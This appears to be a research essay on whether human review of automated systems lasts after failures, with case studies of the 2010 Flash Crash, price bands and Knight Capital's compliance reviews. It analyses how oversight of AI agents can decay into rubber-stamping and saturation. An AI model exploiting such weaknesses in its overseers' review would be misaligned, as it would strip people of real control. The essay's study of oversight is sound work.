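# Do Human Review Requirements Last After Algorithmic Failures?

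## What counts as human review, and how to tell whether it lasts

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must check an automated system's output or the controls around the system. Regulators impose such rules, and firms set them for themselves. The rules often follow an expensive failure, in which software does something nobody wanted faster than anyone can stop it, and the organisation responsible promises that a person will check from then on. Some laws require human oversight even where no failure has occurred. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Far less information exists on whether people still carry out the reviews a few years later, and whether the reviews still stop errors.

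Poland's job centres show how much practice can differ from a formal rule. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the authority to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, reports that advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. Advisers still kept their formal role, so checking only whether the rule existed would have missed these problems. It is unclear whether advisers ever reviewed the algorithm's decisions seriously. Review may never have begun, in which case Poland isn't an example of review fading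 over time.

### Four kinds of review

People use "human oversight" for jobs that have little in common. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and stepping in to reduce its risks, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. That measure is sensible, but the definition covers both someone who presses a button forty times an hour and someone who reads a spreadsheet once a year. To study which reviews last, it helps to sort them by when the person gets involved.

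With prior approval, a person must agree to an action before it goes ahead. For example, a bank employee releases a payment, or a programmer approves a colleague's change before it is added to the product. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), treat the person "in the loop" as a necessary step in reaching a decision, so a person sees every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates prior approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping (routine approval without independent judgment) when cases arrive too fast.

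In live monitoring, also called "on the loop" review, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it. One person can cover a lot of activity this way if they keep paying attention through long stretches when nothing happens. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian. According to the EDPS, its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone.

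In an appeal, a person reviews a decision after someone affected by it objects. Appeals matter most in automated decision-making, where software makes or largely determines a decision about a person, such as whether they get a benefit or a loan. By the time someone appeals, the harm may already have begun. The reviewer also sees only the cases that people contest, and people who don't know that software made a decision have less reason to contest it.

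Periodic review, or certification of controls, puts the human reviewer furthest from individual cases. At set intervals, someone checks logs, limits and test results, and perhaps signs a statement that the controls work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes this as asynchronous oversight, as opposed to real-time monitoring. It takes little enough work to cover a very large system, but a reviewer working from last quarter's records learns of a particular person's problem late, if at all.

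A firm can replace one kind of human review with another and still truthfully say that humans review its system, so it matters which kind it promised. A person closer to the decision does not necessarily provide better oversight. Baum and Laux argue that someone who simply approves automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that a monitor with a real capacity to intervene may protect people better. On their reading, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, while Article 14 of the AI Act sets the harder standard of effective oversight.

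### Lasting on paper and lasting in practice

"Is the review still there?" has at least four answers, because a requirement can persist at four levels:

1. The rule is still in force.
2. People carry it out. The reviews take place and the forms get their signatures.
3. Reviewers have the time, information and authority to stop an error.
4. Reviewers do stop errors.

Review that meets the last two conditions is substantive. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, makes much the same distinction between substantive review and "ceremonial" sign-off.

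An outsider can usually establish whether a rule is in force by reading it, but the conditions reviewers work under are harder to find out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, knowledge of when and how to do so, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Nobody can audit intention directly, but an organisation can at least avoid undermining it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the other three conditions into things an organisation can check, such as whether operators have a maximum workload per shift, whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and whether anyone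 records the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides.

NASA's history, although it involved no algorithm, shows that a safety office can exist and do its work without the authority it was meant to have. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA set up the office, but according to *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, each NASA centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it oversaw. Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

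A review can also end for reasons other than neglect. The rule may reach a planned end date, someone with the authority to withdraw it may repeal it, or the reviewer may be replaced by a hard block, an automatic limit that the system's operator cannot override. A soft block, which is a warning the operator may click past, does not count as replacement because a person still decides. Decay means the review weakens while the rule stands and nobody has decided to end it. If a manager halves the time for each review, that counts as decay because the manager has not decided to end the requirement.

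Treating these endings as the same would make human review look more fragile than it is. If a firm drops its reviewers because a hard block now stops the same error more reliably, it has arguably kept its promise. Repeal and expiry also leave a public trace, which decay seldom does.

### Why review might fade

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, says researchers first described the bias in aviation. It also reports an experiment in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI product sharply lowered the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists. People with this bias follow bad advice, and they fail to act on problems the machine doesn't flag. Prior approval seems more prone to the first error, and live monitoring to the second. But a reviewer can have this bias on the first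 day, so by itself it explains weak review better than it explains decline, which requires something to change over time.

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it becomes rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory searches in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Its own pooled analysis finds that people can still tell targets from clutter about as well as before, but become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. So the better engineers repair a system after a failure, the fewer errors it makes, and the harder it becomes for reviewers to catch those that remain.

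Normalization of deviance is the process by which skipped safeguards come to seem normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Vaughan developed the idea in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. A formal review before each launch did not break the pattern. Its upper levels depended on analysis from the project engineers below them, so in Vaughan's account, reviewers approved what they should have questioned. NASA hired more safety staff after the accident, but cut them again before the Columbia disaster, following budget cuts and a run of successful flights. Vaughan says ordinary forgetting may have played a part, but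 the White House and Congress also restricted NASA's funding.

Volume and cost can weaken human review even without a psychological cause. Review takes up staff hours that the machine was meant to save. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or changing files) produce more than their overseers can check. Repeated requests also make reviewers less careful, until they approve by reflex. Firms have other demands on their attention, too. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler followed 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that companies responded to an error with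 more drug testing and fewer patent applications, but that this caution later declined. Of the evidence here, the study comes closest to measuring how quickly forgetting happens across many firms, though it tracks attention to safety in general, not human review of a machine.

### Why it might hold

Legal liability gives a firm a continuing reason to keep a reviewer. An essay in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes the reasoning behind many of these rules, which is that a human should be there to correct a machine's errors and take responsibility for them. But a firm can have someone take responsibility without correcting errors, because a reviewer can sign off on decisions without checking them. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Liability therefore probably does more to keep reviews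 happening than to keep them effective.

Audits can reveal more if they test reviewers as well as check paperwork. One way is a seeded test, which plants known errors among reviewers' cases to measure how many they catch. The best-known version is in airport baggage screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects fictitious guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn at once when they have caught a fake, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must go back for training.

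New incidents also revive attention. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, the drug-company study, describes a cycle in which serious errors push firms back toward safety, with added pressure from reporters and government agencies. If human review follows the same cycle, whether a requirement seems to have lasted depends a good deal on the year in which someone checks.

### Why the approval rate says so little

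The share of cases that reviewers approve is the easiest figure to get, but it barely distinguishes careful review from automatic approval when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer who blocks 9 of the harmful actions and nothing else approves 99.91%. A reviewer who clicks through everything approves 100%, a difference of 0.09 percentage points.

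If 50 known errors are planted among the cases, the careful reviewer, who catches nine in ten, should find about 45, and the one who clicks through finds none. The table also includes a reviewer whose catch rate has fallen to six errors in ten and one who blocks one action in a hundred at random. The approval rates exclude the planted cases.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped | Approval rate | Planted errors caught (of 50) |
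|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 0 | 99.91% | about 45 |
| Slipping | 6 | 0 | 99.94% | about 30 |
| Blocks at random | 0 | about 100 | about 99% | 0 or 1 |
| Clicks through | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

By approval rate, the strictest person in the table is the one who blocks at random.

At 30 seconds each, the 10,000 reviews take one person about 83 hours, or two working weeks, and the planted errors add 25 minutes. A reviewer who clicks through one every two seconds finishes in under six hours. A manager who sees only approval rates and wage costs has an incentive to prefer the faster reviewer.

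Re-checking a sample of past decisions can miss harmful approvals. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of logs as an example sampling rate. A 10% sample of the clicking reviewer's approvals would contain one harmful action on average, but about 35% of such samples would contain none, so even an auditor who never makes a mistake would find nothing wrong in them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. These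 changes look like fading scrutiny, and Yu and colleagues lean toward that explanation. But they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period, so the code may have improved and reviewers may have been right to approve more of it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for a drop in review time while approvals hold steady, which is one of the signs of waning attention. In the GitHub data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most likely because the code sat longer in a queue. Most logs record only this elapsed time, not the time spent reading, so they may not show whether reviewers are paying less attention.

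Seeded tests avoid the quality problem because whoever plants the errors knows the right answers. But Becker and colleagues found that planted targets improved people's detection of rare targets only when the two kinds closely resembled each other. A good score on planted errors may likewise be weak evidence that reviewers will catch kinds of error nobody thought to plant.

### What the evidence leaves out

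Human review gets more public attention when it fails than when it works. A serious failure leads to an investigation and a published report, but a reviewer who stops a bad payment usually leaves no public record. Vaughan makes this point about NASA, where the loss of Columbia tends to obscure the mistakes that the reforms after Challenger prevented. Some firms must know how often their reviewers catch errors, but they rarely publish the figures. Even the EDPS checklist, which asks organisations to measure error detection, has them report the results to management and not to the public.

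The documented cases also miss some reviews that have become a formality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that oversight can be saturated long before any specific failure gets through. Until they cause an accident, reviews that have become a formality are as hard to see from outside as reviews that work. The documented cases can therefore show how review fades or lasts, but not what share of requirements end each way.

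Laboratory studies have a milder version of the same problem. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects of rarity, which is consistent with journals favouring striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 results that met their criteria came with enough data to use.

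## The 2010 Flash Crash and the move to automatic trading limits

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was already down about 4% for the day at 2:42 p.m. It lost another 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave Congress these figures five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010).

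Most of the rules that followed the Flash Crash set automatic limits on trading, so it is mainly a case of an automated failure that did not lead to a human review requirement. But people did exercise judgment that day, and the new rules changed what they were allowed to decide.

### How the crash unfolded

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report at the end of September 2010. Their account starts at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, when a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The same investor had once made a comparable sale partly by hand and partly with software that took account of price and time. Selling the first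 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

Because the program's pace was tied to volume, it sold faster as the market got worse. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, had bought some of the contracts and started trading them back and forth. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Despite the high volume, there were few new buyers. The fall spread to shares because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares.

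At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the futures price began to recover.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had set their software to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide whether to resume. Staff had to judge within moments whether prices were real, and many firms cut back or left the market. Some switched to manual trading, but they couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume and covered only some of their usual stocks. Once ordinary bids were gone, orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids of as little as a cent that nobody expected to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from the securities' value minutes earlier.

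Schapiro told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented these absurd trades. That is plausible for any single order, since few people would knowingly sell a $40 share for a cent. But many of the people who intervened that afternoon pulled their firms out of the market to protect them, which left even fewer buyers. The market also had an automatic halt on all trading, but the Dow's 9.16% fall was too small to trigger it.

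The cause remains in dispute. The joint report did not name the seller, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. Pengelly reported in *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* that some market participants rejected the regulators' findings. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, with spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea does not establish how much those orders contributed to the crash.

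The dispute made little difference to the rules. The SEC approved the first of them in June 2010, before its staff had finished their report, and a price limit applies regardless of why the price moves.

### The slow mode and the cancelled trades

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) already had a way to bring people into automatic trading. When a share price moved far enough to reach a "liquidity replenishment point", trading in that stock switched to a manual auction. A designated market maker, a firm responsible for keeping trading in the stock orderly, could then look for more buyers or sellers before automatic trading resumed.

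This slow mode applied only on the NYSE, while other venues kept trading the same shares automatically. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture entered it at 2:46:10, according to a timeline in IFM (2011). A trade in the stock at one cent appeared at 2:47:54.

Some people told the SEC that the slow mode had pushed orders towards markets with fewer buyers, while others said it had attracted buyers to the NYSE. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that regulators at first suspected the slow mode had made the fall worse, but the regulators' final report did not find that it had caused the crisis. Either way, a human check at one exchange offers limited protection when orders can go to other markets instead.

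People also decided which trades to cancel. After the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel those made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the last price before 2:40. Schapiro's early count of affected securities was 286, and the final report gave 326.

For a share last traded at $40, the cutoff was $16. An investor who sold at $15 got the share back, but one who sold at $17 lost $23. FOW noted that many trades at badly depressed prices stood for this reason. Procter & Gamble's shares fell by at most about 37%, so even people who sold them at the lowest price had no remedy.

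Market participants complained to the regulators' staff that the process for cancelling trades was opaque. Trading firms added that this uncertainty made them less willing to buy when prices were falling. A firm that buys a share cheaply and resells it can lose heavily if officials cancel only the purchase. Officials had this much freedom even though the SEC (2009) had approved a common standard for "clearly erroneous" trades seven months before the crash.

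### From circuit breakers to price bands

The first new rules were circuit breakers for individual stocks. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading in certain stocks if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes (SEC, 2010). In September, the SEC (2010) extended the breakers to all stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and to some exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares.

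On the same day, the SEC approved new cancellation rules. Its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) states that the exchanges had proposed these rules to "curtail their discretion". The rules fixed the cutoffs in advance. For an event affecting more than 20 stocks, the cutoff became 30%, or $28 for the $40 share, so the investor who sold at $17 would have got the share back.

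The circuit breakers paused trading only after the price had moved, so the bad trades that set them off had already happened. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which its *Investor Bulletin* describes as a way to prevent such trades. It sets a band around each stock's recent price and bars trades outside it.

During normal trading hours the reference price is the average over the previous five minutes, and the band for a large company's shares is usually 5% on either side. If a stock has averaged $40, the calculation is:

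- lower limit: $40 × 0.95 = $38
- upper limit: $40 × 1.05 = $42

The band is a hard block because no one can sell the stock at $37 while it applies, and neither the seller nor the exchange's staff can approve an exception. If the lowest asking price falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading. The pause gives buyers time to appear. If the company really has lost value, the price can keep falling afterwards within a new band.

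### The test of 24 August 2015

A worldwide sell-off set off by fears about China's economy severely tested the bands on the morning of 24 August 2015. Trading halted 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The TRADE reports that all of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. But Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar, who cited an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. On either figure, the products averaged more than three halts each.

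Human judgment contributed to the trouble this time. The NYSE opened many stocks manually that morning, and nearly half of the securities the funds held did not start trading there at the open. Traders couldn't easily tell what a fund was worth without prices for the shares inside it. Fund prices dropped quickly, and the bands triggered trading halts. Slow openings don't fully explain the disruption, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed shares, which do not open on the NYSE, also swung sharply.

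Restarting trading also caused problems, because some venues resumed before the new bands had come out, and prices could then jump and set off another pause. In January 2017 the SEC approved a change to the plan that made other venues wait until the listing exchange had reopened a stock and new bands had arrived. A commentator in Markets Media's *SEC moves amend circuit breaker rules* said this should reduce repeat pauses. A supporter of the change quoted in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* complained that the cancellation rules still did not match the bands, so nearly seven years after the crash, traders were still unsure which trades would stand in a volatile market.

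The bands remained a pilot until April 2019, when the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made them permanent. It also stopped the exchanges from doubling the width of the bands in the first 15 minutes of trading and added a periodic review of how well the plan works. The exchanges cite their own studies and studies by the SEC's economists, which found that the bands had reduced volatility. The SEC's studies are better evidence because the exchanges designed the plan.

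### What happened to human judgment

When the bands took effect, the NYSE began to phase out its slow mode. It started on 8 April 2013 with the larger stocks that the bands covered first, according to an SEC notice. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reported that the NYSE objected to the change and believed the slow mode had brought benefits. A lawyer's comment in FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Letter on Proposal to Amend Rule 1000 (with Barrentine Comment)* attributes the decision to direction from the SEC. In January 2015 the SEC published the NYSE's proposal to remove what was left of the slow mode and add an automatic limit on the prices at which incoming orders could execute.

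The auctions were replaced because the regulator wanted one rule for every venue, and an auction run by people at a single exchange did not fit. The record contains no evidence that market makers had grown careless about their auctions.

For trading pauses and cancelled trades, regulators largely replaced human judgment instead of mandating it. A fixed 15-second count now does much of what a market maker's auction did, and published cutoffs for cancelling trades replaced a deal that officials made after the close. Speed was a good reason for the change, because manual traders could not keep up on 6 May.

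But on the fully electronic venues, nobody had been checking trades before they went through, so the price bands added protection without replacing a human reviewer. Price bands cannot stop a firm from sending a mistaken order, as Citigroup did before the European flash crash of May 2022. The SEC also requires brokers to review their own trading controls every year, under its Market Access Rule of November 2010.

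People also kept some decisions about trading itself. If the best price on one side of the market lies outside the band but the 15-second rule doesn't apply, the listing exchange can choose whether to pause the stock. The NYSE still has market makers with special duties, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Enhancements to Its Designated Market Maker Program* (2023) describes changes the NYSE proposed to their role. People also continue to review the bands periodically. For example, the SEC rejected a proposed amendment to the plan in September 2024.

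The newest rules leave more to human judgment. Several US exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets wider price bands for these hours. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of a stock's closing price and its last price as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. A stock that closed at $40 and fell to $38 by 7:45 p.m. could trade overnight between $30.40 and $48.

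Trading does not pause automatically when a stock reaches one of these limits. The listing exchange has "the authority, but not the obligation" to halt the stock, and a halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The exchanges explain in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that they expect too few traders at night for an auction to restart trading properly. Using data from an existing overnight venue, they estimate that the bands would affect about one security a day. Staff can plausibly consider one case a night carefully, which nobody could have done for 20,000 trades in twenty minutes.

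This discretion may be temporary. The exchanges intend to propose new overnight rules in 2027 that more closely resemble the daytime system. They expect the changes to include bands that move with the market, but they don't list automatic pauses.

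## Knight Capital and the required annual review of trading controls

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of orders by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's Market Access Rule already required brokers to review their trading controls every year and their chief executives to certify them. Knight had carried out reviews, and its chief executive had signed a certificate that March.

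### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken Power Peg, but this caused no trouble while nobody used it.

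In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new NYSE program that handled small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. On 27 July it began installing the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

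Seven servers handled the new orders correctly on 1 August. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

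Knight's staff had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the open in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen gave no alerts and did not display limits, so staff had to know them already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

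Knight therefore had people monitoring its trading live, and they saw the problem early. But they lacked the information to understand it and had no procedure for stopping it.

### Automatic limits and human checks in one rule

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It had proposed the rule before the Flash Crash, and one broker, Wedbush, submitted a comment on the proposal in March 2010 (SEC, 2014). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access through their own connection. Most of it took effect on 14 July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure.

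Part of the rule requires a broker's systems to automatically reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have written procedures for supervising their market access. At least once a year, they must review whether their controls and procedures are effective, and document the review. The chief executive must then certify each year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place.

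An annual review is a poor way to catch a particular mistake. Knight's technicians began installing the new code only five days before the failure, and no yearly check would have found the missed server in time. But a good review could have shown that nothing would stop the router if it malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component failed and what would limit the harm.

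### How Knight reviewed itself

Knight's compliance department began assessing the firm's controls before the rule took effect, and concluded that the controls complied with it. According to the SEC, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not block an order. They also documented too little of their evaluation for later reviewers to spot these gaps.

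Knight's written description of its controls was also incomplete. It initially left out one of the firm's largest trading groups, and it omitted another desk until July 2012, even though that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate the controls.

Knight had several layers of review. A supervisory control group conducted the reviews, a senior member of the relevant business unit had to approve the group's work, and the firm's procedures called for a compliance analyst to check that work twice a year. But staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that controls existed. The procedure for judging whether the controls were reasonable also left out limits on the firm's total capital and checks for duplicate orders, two of the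 controls most likely to have contained the runaway router.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. That was a serious omission, because automatic limits can't replace a human reviewer for this kind of question.

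In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC treated the wording as a violation, but accepted that it was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. The report he relied on, which included signed statements from eight senior employees, contained a similar error. Correct wording would not have stopped the router. It matters more that he signed knowing that the description of the controls was still being revised.

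The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, which may help explain the confusion among Knight's staff. Still, the rule called for a review of "overall effectiveness", and a list of controls does not assess how well they work.

### The settlement and the consultant

Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant. The case was the SEC's first under the rule, although WilmerHale notes that two exchanges had already brought their own. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in the failure.

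The consultant had far more power than Knight's own reviewers. The SEC gave the consultant access to the firm's files and staff. The review included software development, order routers, automatic capital limits and responses to incidents. Knight could propose alternatives to a recommendation, but if the two sides failed to agree, it had to follow the consultant's recommendation. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without approval from SEC staff. The consultant could not take other work from the firm for two years afterwards.

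After Knight made the changes, the consultant had to certify that the new controls were reasonably designed. A final review of how the firm was applying and auditing them was due within 180 days. The consultant's role then ended as planned, leaving the firm with the ordinary annual review.

The consultant reported to the firm and to SEC staff, and neither appears to have published the findings. NYU SEED, a New York University database of SEC enforcement cases, lists only the order and the press release for this case. The SEC considered repairs that Knight had already made, but its order does not describe them.

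Three months before the settlement, Knight merged with GETCO, another trading company, to form KCG Holdings. Virtu Financial bought KCG in 2017. Without the consultant's reports, outsiders cannot tell what Knight changed or whether the changes survived the merger and the sale.

### Hollow reviews at other brokers

Other brokers later had similar failures. Merrill Lynch had hard blocks on large orders and reviewed them periodically, but set many of the limits too high to be useful. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), one limit allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. A reviewer who tested that block with an order for 6 million shares would have found that it worked, even though it would have let through an order for 500,000 shares, more than six days' trading.

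Merrill's reviewers made this mistake. They confirmed that the controls were functioning as expected but did not consider whether such high limits were effective, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the legal blog SEC Actions. Merrill's mistaken orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April 2013, an order to sell 381,020 shares in Qualys, a software company, sent the price down by more than 99% in under two seconds.

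Merrill paid $12.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, which included violations of the certification requirement in 2013 and 2014. It reduced some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000 only after the SEC started investigating.

How well automatic limits work also depends on who can switch them off. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. Automatic blocks should have stopped the orders, but the SEC (2015) found that an employee had lifted several of them. Goldman had not properly explained its policy on the blocks to the employees responsible for them.

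Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. It lost only about $38 million because exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. The firm paid a $7 million penalty. The case did not concern Goldman's annual review, but a thorough review would cover who can lift a block and whether they know when to.

Wedbush's review barely addressed the controls that the rule covers. The firm gave about 50 trading firms access to US markets, and together they traded around 10 billion shares a month. Most used trading platforms that let customers change the risk settings themselves.

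The SEC (2014) alleged that Wedbush conducted only one review related to this business between July 2011 and January 2013. On a Friday in March 2012, a compliance officer asked two internal auditors to look at five areas of the firm. Their report was dated the following Monday. In one page on high-frequency trading and exchange-traded funds, they concluded that the controls were adequate, without mentioning the Market Access Rule or any specific control Wedbush had adopted to comply with it.

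The compliance officer copied that part word for word into a report to management and the board. Wedbush's president certified compliance that Friday, relying on the report and on assurances from the executive who ran the division. That executive's bonus depended partly on the division's profits, which depended largely on how much its customers traded. The SEC (2014) announced in November 2014 that Wedbush had admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $2.44 million and hire an independent consultant.

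Wilson-Davis, a Utah broker, had a yearly checklist that included testing its market access controls. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016), an assistant signed the checklist for 2012, 2013 and 2014 without testing whether the controls on the firm's own traders complied with the market access rule. Paul Davis, the chief executive, signed the annual certificates, but he was not familiar with the rule and did not know who at the firm was responsible for complying with it.

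Davis paid a $25,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. He was the first chief executive the SEC charged with violating the certification requirement. The charge rested partly on his failure to make reasonable inquiries about the annual review, so the SEC expects chief executives to do more than sign what colleagues provide. His certificates, like Knight's, covered only "processes". He signed one of them in 2014, after the SEC had rejected that wording in the Knight case.

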